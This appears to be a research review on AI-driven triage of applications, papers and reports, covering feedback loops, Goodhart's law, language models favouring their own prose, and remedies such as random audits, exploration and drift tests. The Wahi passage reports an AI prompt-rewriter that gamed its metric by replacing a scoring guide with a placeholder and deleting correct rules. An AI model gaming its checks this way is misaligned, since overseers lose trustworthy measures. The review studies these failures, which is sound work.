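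Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias can grow before the usual signs of collapse appear. Their results support this for the first round, when the gap widened in all four versions although accuracy and general knowledge had barely changed. The evidence that the gap keeps widening is weaker. In the restarted version with real openings, the gap jumped to 17.5 in the first round and was only 17.9 in the fifth, which looks more like the steady traits that Roe and colleagues found than runaway growth. Restarting clearly protected general knowledge, but it didn't reliably keep the gap small.

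Perplexity, a common measure of quality, would have hidden the problem. In the version that continued training and used real openings, perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 while the gender gap widened and general knowledge fell. But the researchers measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and a model can easily predict its own output.

This evidence about triage is limited because it comes from one small model over five rounds, and the profession labels came from the real data, not from the model. The image classifiers that Taori and Hashimoto tested did train on model-made labels, but the photographs were real. Neither study combines machine-written submissions with labels from the triage model, so neither shows how a text classifier would behave after many rounds of both.

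### Rare but legitimate cases

Triage most resembles the part of model collapse in which rare cases are lost, because triage is a form of selection. Developers often filter generated data before training on it to try to keep quality high. Qiao and colleagues prove that this filtering alone can cause collapse, even when all the data that pass the filter stay in the training pool.

In their model, the filter keeps a fixed share of the generated cases, those closest to a target. The pool's average moves towards the target, and its variance shrinks towards zero at least as fast as t^(−ψ), where t is the number of rounds. If ψ were 0.5, for example, the variance would fall to roughly a third of its original value after ten rounds and a tenth after 100. Without the filter, the variance would have settled at 98% of its original value with 100 cases a round.

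Qiao and colleagues also tested filters on image generators. They divided real photographs unevenly among ten parties, so each party had a skewed reference set. In each round, the filter kept a quarter of the images the generator produced. When the reference set contained only aeroplanes, the other nine kinds of image quickly became rarer.

After ten rounds on a standard set of small photographs, a filter that kept the images nearest the centre of a skewed reference scored 0.35 for diversity, where higher is better. Random selection scored 0.48, and a method that combined the ten parties' references without sharing their photographs scored 0.58. The first filter beat random selection on photographs of faces, probably because faces resemble each other. Filters also helped when each party had a representative sample. The pool contained only generated images, with real ones serving only as references,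 so the test was harsher than one using an archive that keeps real cases.

A triage model trained on past winners has a narrow reference of this kind. It can easily misclassify a rare but legitimate submission as poor because it has few similar examples. Jarvis and colleagues similarly warn that automated filters may remove authentic but uncommon usage, such as words that a community has reclaimed, and leave mainstream or generated text in place. They also expect dialects and less widely used languages to suffer most from collapse, since these are already rare in the data. Their argument rests on earlier research, not a new experiment, but it gives a complaints bureau or an employer good reason to check how its model scores such writing.

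The loss would work differently in triage than in a generator. Suppose an employer gets 1,000 applicants every year, including ten nurses who became programmers, and six of those ten would do well. The triage model ranks all ten too low for anyone to read their applications, and the database records them as "rejected". Misjudging those six would lower the model's overall accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

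The nurses keep applying, so they stay in the intake, but after five years the archive holds 50 rejections of people like them, all made by the model. Keeping the old data would preserve at least one example of the career for a generator. But even if the archive also includes one nurse whom the employer hired years ago and who did well, a triage model fitted to those 51 cases would estimate the next nurse's chance of success at about 2%, when the true figure is 60%.

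## How decisions drift from quality towards what the model rewards

The employer that kept rejecting nurses wanted good programmers, but its triage model selected applicants who resembled earlier hires. Any proxy can stop matching the quality it stands for, and the mismatch matters more the harder an institution selects on the proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975 in a discussion of British monetary policy. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

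### Four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), distinguish four ways in which this happens.

The regressional variant occurs even if nobody changes their behaviour. A score reflects merit plus some error, so the highest scores tend to combine high merit with lucky errors. Suppose a funding agency accepts the 10% of proposals with the highest scores, and that scores and merit both follow a bell curve with a correlation of r. If both are measured in standard deviations from the average, then

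expected merit = r × score

If scores follow a bell curve and an agency accepts the top 10% of proposals, the accepted scores average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If scores have a correlation of 0.6 with merit, the accepted proposals' merit averages 0.6 × 1.755 = 1.05 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation is 0.3, their merit averages only 0.53, and the share with below-average merit rises from about 10% to 29%. An agency that looks only at scores would not notice the difference, because accepted scores average 1.755 in both cases. The correlation can weaken when a writing tool spreads, as happened on Freelancer.com, where tailored cover letters stopped predicting good work.

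In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. A security team's model may have learnt from bug reports of up to three pages that longer reports more often describe real faults. It would then put a 20-page AI-written report at the top of the queue, although its training data included no outcomes for reports of that length.

The causal variant occurs when the proxy correlates with merit but doesn't cause it. Proposals with detailed budgets may do well because careful investigators write them. If the agency advises everyone to itemise their budgets, budgets get longer without the research improving.

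In the adversarial variant, people exploit the triage system for their own goals. Suppose a complaints bureau gives priority to complaints that cite a statute. A firm that files complaints for paying clients can have a language model add a citation to every one, which moves its weak cases ahead of strong cases from people who wrote their own complaints without a citation.

Institutions at least chose these proxies, or could find them among a model's inputs. A general language model doing the triage may also reward writing that resembles its own, a criterion no institution would choose.

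### Résumés rewritten by the screening model

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) ran the most detailed test of self-preference in triage, described in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They used 2,245 résumés from the website LiveCareer, which job seekers in 24 occupations had written before generative AI was common. They removed the short summary at the top of each résumé and had a language model write a new one from the rest, about as long as most human summaries.

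A model then compared its own summary with the human-written one for the same candidate and picked the stronger. Its input was only the two summaries, in random order. Xu and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5-72B, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA.

Bias here is the share of pairs in which a model picked its own summary minus the share in which it picked the human one. A model that picks its own summary in 91 of 100 pairs and the human one in the other 9 has a bias of 82 percentage points. Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, by 26 to 98 points.

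Some of this could be because the models wrote better summaries. The researchers therefore used a regression to adjust for differences in length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. If β is the advantage that remains for the model's own text, in log odds, the adjusted bias is

e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β)

The five largest models still had biases of 67 to 82 points towards their own text, with GPT-4o the highest. The bias was 28 points for Mistral-7B and about 12 for the middle-sized LLaMA, while the smallest LLaMA showed none.

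As a second check, 18 annotators each compared 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest LLaMA consistently chose their own summaries over human ones, even when the annotators thought the human summary was better. The check was small, with three annotators per comparison.

The models showed much less bias against each other's summaries. After the adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 15.5 points over LLaMA's and 12 points over GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. When the researchers used the annotators' choices as the standard of quality, none of these biases between models was statistically significant. Much of the bias against human résumés may therefore be a general preference for AI prose.

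Job seekers may be more likely to ask a model to polish their summary than to write a new one. When the models only revised the human summaries, most still favoured their own versions, though generally by less.

Xu and colleagues entered each of five candidates twice in a simulated competition, once with the human summary and once with one written by the screening model. The model then shortlisted four of the ten résumés. Over 30 runs per occupation, three screening models were on average 23% to 60% more likely to shortlist résumés with their own summaries, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture. Real candidates also differ in experience and skills, so the summary would probably matter less in a real competition than between two versions of the same candidate's résumé.

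They also tried two remedies. In the first, they told the model to judge only a résumé's content and ignore whether a human or an AI had written it. In the second, they added the two small LLaMA models and took a majority vote.

| Screening model | Original bias (points) | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

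The majority vote reduces bias but doesn't necessarily improve judgement. If the two extra judges flipped coins, the vote would still halve the bias, from 82 points to 41 for GPT-4o. An employer would need to check that the panel could still recognise a good candidate.

### A preference for AI prose in general

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked language models to choose between two items, such as products or academic papers, one described by an AI and the other by a human. On average, the models chose the AI-described items more often than people did.

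The preprint *AI-AI Bias* (2024) used descriptions of 109 products from an online shop and abstracts of 100 scientific papers. When GPT-4 had written one of the two descriptions, it recommended the product with that description about 88% of the time. Research assistants preferred GPT-4's description only 28% of the time. For abstracts, the figures were 77% for GPT-4 and 60% for people. The researchers concluded that the models were biased in the product test, but that GPT-4 might simply have written better abstracts.

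Models from other developers made similar choices. Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B recommended the product with the description written by GPT-4 at least 95% of the time. An applicant may therefore benefit from AI-written prose without knowing which model the employer uses.

The human comparison was small and used research assistants instead of real shoppers. GPT-4 also tended to pick whichever product came first. Because the researchers showed each pair in both orders, this tendency can't explain the preference for AI text and would have hidden some of it.

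### When a model's favourite is also the best

These experiments used older models, but newer ones also favour their own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

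All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The average ranks below are derived from the results for four of the eight.

| Model | Place it gave its own answers | Place the other seven models gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, but the other models also ranked it best overall, so its high ratings of its own work mostly matched theirs. GPT-5.6 Sol rated its own work more highly than the other models did. Qwen 3.8 27B was slightly biased towards its own work, but it rarely ranked itself ahead of another model, so counting wins would have missed the bias.

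Hiding the models' names does not remove the bias, because Ansari and colleagues found slightly less of it when they showed the names. Removing the scoring rubric made almost no difference. The models were probably responding to style or to the kinds of reasoning and evidence they use themselves.

Scores and ranks also gave different results. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the other models did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competing answers because it scored those even more harshly. An institution that uses such a model with a fixed pass mark might reject text in the model's own style, while one that reads the top of a ranked queue would favour it.

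In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models each wrote data science projects and graded all the models' projects, including their own. On average, a model gave its own final projects about 9 percentage points more than the other graders did. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own 37 points more, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which the other graders considered the two best writers, gave theirs 7 and 3 points less. Those two were also the strictest graders overall, so their lower self-grades don't show that they judged their own work more harshly than other models' work.

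An institution that chooses an AI judge that doesn't favour its own output can still end up with one that prefers a particular company's style. In *VibeVideoBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that make videos by writing code, two of the three judges favoured their own model's videos by about a sixth of a point. The third, Gemini 4 Argon, showed no clear preference for its own videos but favoured Claude's by about the same amount.

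### Why bias and quality are hard to separate

A model may prefer its own answer because it is biased towards its own output or because the answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies of self-preference didn't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so requires a measure of quality that is independent of the judge's preferences.

The outside judges in the medical study were also language models. They all tended to prefer longer answers, and doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places. If doctors would prefer shorter answers, the whole panel could be wrong. The researchers published before finishing their check with doctors.

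Human judgements help, although raters disagree and must be paid. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, measures how much more a judge favours a related model's answers than human raters do, then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated judges. The result was positive for most pairs of judge and writer. Statistical controls, like those in the résumé study, are cheaper but cover only the features that researchers measure. They may also remove real differences in quality, since the features they adjust for are part of what makes a clear summary better.

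Tasks with known answers avoid most of this. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers to mathematics, factual and programming questions, with exactly one right answer in each pair. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in mathematics, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

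Both figures can be high because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is the correct one in 96 of 100 pairs, and it picks its own answer in all 96 and in three of the other four. It is then right in 96 of the 99 cases where it picks its own answer, but it catches only one of its four mistakes. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this kind of error in the experiments.

There is no answer key for judging applications, and a well-written application doesn't necessarily come from a better applicant. In the résumé study, both summaries described the same person, so even if the AI summary was clearer, that wouldn't show who would do the job better. Favoring the better-written application can therefore be unfair to applicants, even when the judgment of the writing is right, unless clear writing is part of the job.

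### What happened at the journals

Scientific publishing provides field evidence of how far polished text and merit can diverge. Human editors and reviewers made the decisions in the studies below, so the results show how polish changed as a proxy for merit before any triage model learnt from it.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* covers 2.1 million papers posted to three public archives between January 2018 and June 2024. Kusumegi and colleagues measured writing complexity by sentence and word length. They also checked which of the papers posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

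AI-assisted papers had more complex prose than other papers, but among them greater complexity went with a lower chance of publication, the reverse of the pattern in other papers. Promotional language showed the same reversal. The reversal also appeared when the researchers used reviewers' scores instead of publication for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine learning conference, including rejected ones. Authors who adopted AI posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive, so the papers that showed the reversed pattern were becoming more common.

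Gartenberg and colleagues had access to every first submission to *Organization Science* since 2021 and its outcome. Submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT's release, and nearly all of the growth came from papers with AI writing. The table shows the outcomes for papers submitted after the release, grouped by how much AI writing a detector found in their abstracts.

| AI score of abstract | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
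|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use of AI made no clear difference, while heavy use was associated with far worse results. The editors probably didn't know which papers were AI-written. Readability explained only part of the gap. After the researchers adjusted for readability and submission date, a fully AI-written abstract was still associated with a rejection rate 27 percentage points higher at this first stage. The difference fell to 19 points when they also adjusted for the editor and for whether all the authors worked in countries where English is not the main language.

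But in comparisons of papers by the same author, AI use no longer had a significant effect on decisions. This suggests that AI writing may mostly indicate which authors, or which kinds of project, produce weak papers. A triage model that learnt to penalise AI style would then be using another proxy for quality. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* similarly argues that journals should judge scholarly quality, not the use of a tool.

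The two studies also interpret the same readability formula in opposite ways. Kusumegi and colleagues treat a hard-to-read abstract as complex writing, which used to accompany good work. Gartenberg and colleagues treat it as bad writing, and found that editors at their journal rejected easier abstracts slightly less often. A triage model trained on one field's papers could therefore misjudge submissions in another field, even before AI changes how people write them.

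Goodhart's law applied to authors too. Many business schools reward publication in the 24 journals that the University of Texas at Dallas has used to rank schools since 2005. Gartenberg and colleagues identified 48 schools whose output in those journals grew strongly after the ranking began, and matched them with 48 whose output grew less. After ChatGPT's release, submissions to *Organization Science* rose more in the first group than in the second, and essentially all of the difference was in papers with AI writing. The researchers inferred the schools' incentives from publication records, so the evidence only suggests that publication targets encouraged the rise in submissions.

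Reviews have also changed, and a journal might use them as training labels. By early 2026, over 30% of the journal's reviews contained some AI writing. AI-written reviews focused more on theory and less on data than other reviews of the same paper. They had no detectable effect on whether editors rejected a paper, perhaps because editors gave them little weight. A triage model trained directly on the reviewers' comments would learn from the AI-written ones without an editor to discount them.

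Later publication is an imperfect label too. Among papers that *Organization Science* rejected, the researchers found 1.9% of the most heavily AI-written ones in other journals, none of them selective, compared with 0.8% of those with little or no AI. The numbers are small, and many of the rejected papers were probably still under review elsewhere, but a label that counted publication in any journal would have favoured the group the editors liked least.

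### From a style preference to a policy

Retraining can turn a model's mild preference into something close to a rule. Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people apply for 300 interviews, and half of them write their applications with the same language model that the employer uses for screening. The model favours its own style and shortlists 200 of the AI users and 100 of the others.

The employer saves these decisions as labels and trains a small ranking model on them. If style were the model's only input, it would score AI users at 0.4 and everyone else at 0.2. The next year, every AI user would rank above every other applicant, and AI users would get all 300 interviews. A real model would also use experience and qualifications, so the change would be less extreme, but nobody at the employer would have decided to prefer AI prose. If applicants noticed who got interviews, more of them would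 adopt the same tool, and the archive would contain fewer successful applications in any other style.

The labels determine the direction of the drift. A model trained on the decisions at *Organization Science* would probably learn to mark down heavily AI-written abstracts, because the editors rejected them more often. If the screening model made the labels, the next version would instead learn that model's preferences. For a related reason, the simulated college described earlier, which labelled its own applicants, accepted more of them each round.

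Researchers have tested parts of this process, but not the whole of it.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Applicants write with AI | Field data from several intakes |
| A language model prefers AI-written text | Controlled experiments |
| The preference changes who makes a shortlist | Simulation with real résumés |
| Applicants choose a tool because the screening model likes its style | Inferred |
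| Staff follow the model's recommendation | Strong effect in a laboratory, little or none in an admissions experiment |
| The institution saves the model's choices as labels | Assumed in formal models, with no documented case for AI-written submissions |
| Retraining strengthens the style preference | Inferred from proofs and simulations of similar loops |

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that a feedback loop is already operating, in which biased outputs influence human decisions, the results enter the data for later models, and biases grow with each generation. They cite evidence that models have biases, that people copy them, and that many biases are stronger in newer models. This evidence does not show that the human decisions caused the stronger biases, because developers also change many other things between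 generations.

### Tests that hide the drift

An institution would normally test a retrained model before using it. If the test compares the new model's decisions with the old model's, it can't reveal the old model's errors, and the new model scores higher for repeating them.

Suppose the old model sorted 1,000 applications, accepting 100 weak ones and rejecting 100 good ones, so its true accuracy is 80%. The new model makes the same decision on 950 of them, which gives it an accuracy of 95% on a test scored against the old model's decisions. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 85%, depending on how many of its 50 changes were corrections, which the test can't measure. An institution that always picks the highest score would choose an exact copy of the old model, which would score 100%, over a model that corrected all 200 errors, which would score 80%.

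Using a second language model as the examiner may not help if both come from the same developer. In the medical study, models ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than outsiders did, although this average includes models' rankings of their own answers. An employer could replace its screening model, test the new one with a related model and get a reassuring result because the two share a style.

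Examiners can also miss serious faults. Alexander took one good data science project, planted seven faults in it one at a time, and had all seven models grade each version. Only one fault, the use of simulated data, substantially lowered the marks.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a company that let such tests decide which changes to keep. In one system, a language model rated code quality from 1 to 5, while a second model repeatedly rewrote the first one's instructions. The system kept whichever version produced ratings closest to the reference ratings. In an early prototype, the second model replaced the entire scoring guide with a meaningless placeholder. The first model then produced no usable ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the original ratings of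 4 and 5 had been. The system therefore adopted the placeholder as an improvement.

Engineers provided the reference ratings for 15 of the 54 collections of code. A model tuned to match their ratings provided the other 39, so most of the test measured agreement with another model. This probably didn't cause the failure, since a constant guess can beat a bad judge on human labels too.

In a separate legal compliance system, human contract reviewers provided the original labels, but the software that loaded them reversed some of the reviewers' decisions. Wahi reports that the automatic rewriting then deleted correct compliance rules to make the output match a wrong label. These are one engineer's accounts of small tests, and the systems rewrote instructions instead of retraining a model on submissions. Still, they are among the few field reports of a wrong label changing a working system's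 rules while its measured performance improved.

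## Ways to keep retraining tied to real quality, and their costs

The compliance system that deleted its own correct rules was improving by its own measure because that measure relied on a wrong label. Labelling by chance and regularisation can stabilise a retraining loop, but they provide no new information about which submissions are good. An institution has to pay for independent labels to get that information.

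### Random audits

In a random audit, the institution picks submissions by lottery, including ones the model would reject. Reviewers grade them without seeing the score, and the institution compares the grades with the model's decisions. To estimate an error rate of about p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, it needs

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Estimating an error rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 384 cases (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009). At 20 minutes each, the audit takes 128 hours of reading. Halving the margin to 1.5 points takes four times as many cases. The number of cases barely changes between an intake of 100,000 and one of a million, but a journal with 1,000 submissions would need only 278 for the 3-point margin.

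A plain lottery also picks few rare cases. If 1% of applicants are nurses who became programmers, an audit of 384 would include about four of them. The institution can sample some groups more heavily if it corrects for this by weighting each case by one over its chance of selection.

Suppose a model accepts 2,000 of 10,000 submissions, and the institution audits 200 acceptances and 200 rejections. Each audited acceptance then represents 10 submissions, and each audited rejection represents 40. If reviewers find 30 wrong acceptances and 16 wrong rejections, the model made about 30 × 10 = 300 wrong acceptances and 16 × 40 = 640 wrong rejections, for an estimated total of 940 errors, or 9.4%. Without the weights, the institution would estimate an error rate of 46 out of 400, or 11.5%, and would think wrong acceptances were the bigger problem.

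The audited cases can also go into the next training set with the same weights. But a careless grade on one rejected submission then counts as 40 mistakes, so it makes sense to have two people grade each of those submissions.

The model's scores can make an estimate from a small audit more precise. If the scores imply that 30% of all submissions are good, but average 6 points too high in the audit, the corrected estimate is 24%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends it to models whose deployment changes the data, with tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data and on a system that routes questions between language models.

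An audit is only as good as the reviewers' judgement, and reviewers who mistake polish for merit will confirm the model's mistakes.

### Letting in some low-scored cases

Reviewers can't supply every missing label. For example, an employer can't learn how rejected applicants would have done in a job without hiring a few of them.

Lending data show how much uncertainty remains when outcomes for rejected applicants are unknown. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications to the online lender LendingClub from 2012. The lender rejected 337,277 of them, and 8,644 of the 53,367 loans it made ended in default. From these figures alone, the default rate if everyone had received a loan could be anywhere from 2% to 89%. Lending to 384 randomly chosen rejected applicants would have allowed the lender to estimate that rate to within about 4 percentage points, but it would have lost whatever those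 borrowers failed to repay.

Computer scientists call such deliberate departures from the model's advice "exploration". The most relevant estimate of its cost in hiring comes from *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024). They used applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science, and built two models to choose whom to interview. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, so if two applicants had the same predicted chance, it ranked the one whose type the firm knew less about higher. Both models kept learning from the results of their choices.

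| Who chose the interviewees | Share later hired | Share Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Model without exploration | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model with exploration | 27% | 24.3% |

Exploration lowered hiring success by five points compared with the ordinary model, but both models did far better than the recruiters. These results are estimates from past records. The firm never interviewed many of the people the models chose, so Li and colleagues inferred their outcomes from similar applicants it did interview, using weights like those in an audit. Auditors set the chances of selection themselves, but Li and colleagues had to estimate the weights and assume that recruiters knew little beyond what was in the résumé. The study also measured whether the firm hired someone, not whether that person did well. The résumés predate ChatGPT, since the first draft dates from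 2020.

In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, making 8% of decisions at random lowered the total score by only 0.5% to 0.6%. A bad hire probably costs much more than a badly handled debt, so an employer shouldn't expect the loss from random decisions to be that small.

*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) proposes two ways to limit the cost. The first is to cap both how often the institution explores and how far below the pass mark it goes. With a pass mark of 60, for example, an employer might interview 5% of the applicants who score between 45 and 60 and nobody below 45. The paper proves that this can correct a biased model when scores follow a distribution with a single peak, and supports the proof with experiments on synthetic and real data. The second is to offer a trial, such as a very small loan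 or a short contract, which costs less than full admission but is a noisier test, so the model may take longer to improve.

The floor at 45 could leave the worst errors uncorrected. If a model scores every former nurse at 20, retraining would never correct that unless the employer also picked a few applicants at random from the bottom. In a competition for limited places, each of those picks also takes a place from someone with a higher score, who may reasonably ask for an explanation.

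### A fixed test set

An institution can set aside several hundred independently labelled cases, never train on them, and test every new version of the model on them before deployment. No version has influenced these labels, so any errors a new version copies from the previous one are marked wrong. Because the cases stay the same, a lower score than the previous version's must come from a change in the model.

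The test set gets less useful with age. Cases from 2024 contain no text from later language models, so a triage model could score perfectly on them while misjudging half of this year's submissions. Staff who use the test set to choose among many model versions will also gradually favor versions that happen to suit those cases. Staff can address this by adding a dated batch from each year's audit and reporting results for each batch separately. A drop in accuracy on only the newest batch suggests that the submissions have changed, while a drop on older batches suggests that retraining has damaged the model.

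New batches take time, and a new language model can change the intake within weeks. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an observed shift on older data with known labels, then measures how well the model performs. A triage operator could similarly have a new language model rewrite the test cases and check how far the scores move. The old quality labels would still apply if the rewriting changed only the prose.

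### Detecting drift that the model causes

Standard drift detectors raise an alarm when the inputs or the error rate change. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that research on these detectors addresses how to tell whether something changed but not what to do about it, and that operators conventionally respond to an alarm by retraining. In *What Changed?* (2026), detectors that track errors also raised alarms when only the mix of inputs had changed, even though retraining was not needed. In triage, unnecessary retraining can do harm because it brings in more labels that the model influenced.

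None of this shows whether the model itself caused the change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for that, called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection. It temporarily replaces the model's decisions with an artificial pattern and then reverses the pattern.

For example, a complaints bureau could alternate every 1,000 complaints between giving priority to those that cite a statute and those that don't. If complaints citing a statute become more common while they get priority and rarer while they don't, the bureau's decisions are changing its intake. An outside trend, such as a new law, would be unlikely to reverse each time the bureau switched. The method compares the first and last 100 cases of each period and applies a statistical test to the changes.

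In simulations of 100,000 cases, longer periods made the effect easier to detect. When there was no effect, the method gave false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs. The researchers also added artificial feedback to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect on the water quality and loan data, except when the feedback was very weak. It failed completely on the credit card data, in which only 0.17% of cases were fraud.

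The method works badly when an ordinary classifier handles some of the cases. In one set of runs, detection fell from 100% to 58% when the classifier handled a quarter of them, and to 4% when it handled half. The classifier had pushed the data into a stable state, so there was no further change to detect. An institution that has used the same triage model for years might therefore find nothing, even if the model has already reshaped all the submissions the institution receives.

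The test also requires deliberately making wrong decisions about real people, and Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with known feedback to try it on. Slow intakes also make the test hard to run. If grant applicants respond to last year's awards, each period has to last at least a year, so 100 periods would take at least a century.

Later work takes a simpler approach to a related question. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, test whether predictions change outcomes by assigning the predictions at random. A funding agency could show reviewers a random high or low score and see whether their verdicts differ. If a share a of proposals succeeds with a low score and b with a high one, the minimum number of cases in each group is

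N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% requires about 175 cases per group, and detecting a rise from 30% to 32% requires about 4,100 per group. At these sizes, the expected result only just reaches statistical significance, so about half of such experiments would miss a real effect. Doubling the group sizes would raise the detection rate to roughly 80%.

By the formula, the university admissions experiment needed about 19,300 applicants per group to detect a difference as small as the one it found, but it had only 19,545 in total. It could easily have missed a real influence on the officers.

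Gower-Winter and Krempl also used records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed its recommendations in random positions. Position had a tiny effect on clicks in the men's section, and the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000.

Another approach is to build models that resist the drift. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) describes a classifier designed to find features that keep their meaning after the model has changed the data. It also argues that ordinary incremental retraining may not work when a model changes the data in this way. It is unclear whether prose has any such features left.

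### Limiting who can submit, and how often

Audits and tests don't reduce the number of submissions, so several institutions have restricted the intake itself. Bugcrowd runs a platform on which security researchers report software faults to companies for a reward. Early in 2026 its queue grew by 334% in three weeks, almost entirely from poor reports with thin evidence and templated text. In March it introduced four rules:

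- permanent bans for mass-producing submissions
- a 30-day suspension after ten invalid reports in a row
- an identity check at the same threshold
- a rule against "squatting" when a company launches a new programme

It also limits how many reports new researchers can send. Its account gives no figures for the queue afterwards, so readers can't tell how well the rules worked.

The suspension rule at least depends on whether the reports were valid, not on how they read. A researcher whose reports are valid 30% of the time has a 3% chance that any given ten in a row are all invalid. The chance is 90% for someone who sends mostly machine-made guesses and is valid 1% of the time, and 35% for an honest beginner whose reports are valid 10% of the time, so the rule will also suspend many people who are still learning.

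The National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2025) announced in the Federal Register that it would accept at most six applications a year from any principal investigator, starting with the deadline of 25 September 2025. New applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions all count, but training and conference grants are exempt. According to the notice, AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Applications count towards the year of their advisory council meeting, according to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132*, so one sent in one year can count towards the next year's six.

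NIH expected the cap to affect relatively few investigators, which also limits what it can achieve. If 10,000 investigators each used AI to go from one application to three, intake would triple without anyone reaching the limit. The cap is hardest on people who join many collaborations or have to resubmit often, whatever the quality of their work. The same notice rules out applications "substantially developed" by AI, and NIH says it finds them with detection software, which makes errors. According to Bugcrowd, the computer security conference CCS has its own cap of seven papers.

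Charging a fee for each submission would discourage people from sending them in bulk. Suppose a valid bug report earns $500. A sender whose reports are valid 1% of the time earns an average of $5 per report, so a $10 fee would make sending them unprofitable. A beginner whose reports are valid 10% of the time earns an average of $50 per report and could still profit, but would pay an average of $100 in fees before the first reward. A fee would be much harder to defend at a complaints bureau or benefits office, because the people with the strongest cases may have the least money.

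Identity checks make bans harder to evade, since a banned sender can otherwise open a new account. But they can also shut out people who lack the right documents or have good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee reporting a fault in their employer's product. Some academics have suggested accepting papers only from email addresses linked to a known researcher or institution, which would exclude independent scholars.

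None of these limits corrects a label. Anyone they keep out also disappears from the data for the next model.

### Evidence that is harder to fake

An institution can also rely less on prose and ask for evidence that is difficult to produce without real merit.

| Evidence | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible proof | Anyone can run it and see whether it works | Few fields have an equivalent |
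| Supervised work sample | Shows the applicant doing the job | Takes staff time |
| Live interview | Lets staff ask follow-up questions | Predicts performance only modestly |
| Track record | Other people have already judged the work | Newcomers don't have one |

Reproducible proof is the best of these for retraining, because the label comes from running the code. Bugcrowd argues that people shouldn't have to review a report unless it includes a working demonstration or software can validate it. This would make fluent writing almost irrelevant, but it would also screen out some real faults, such as those that appear only occasionally.

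Work samples need supervision, because applicants can inflate take-home tasks, just as they can inflate cover letters. Interviews are harder to outsource, but even an honest interview is a weak guide to how someone will perform on the job. *Sequential Hiring of Contingent Workers Through Learning-Based Optimization* (2026), a simulation study, sets the correlation between screening scores and productivity at 0.3, citing research on how well interviews predict performance.

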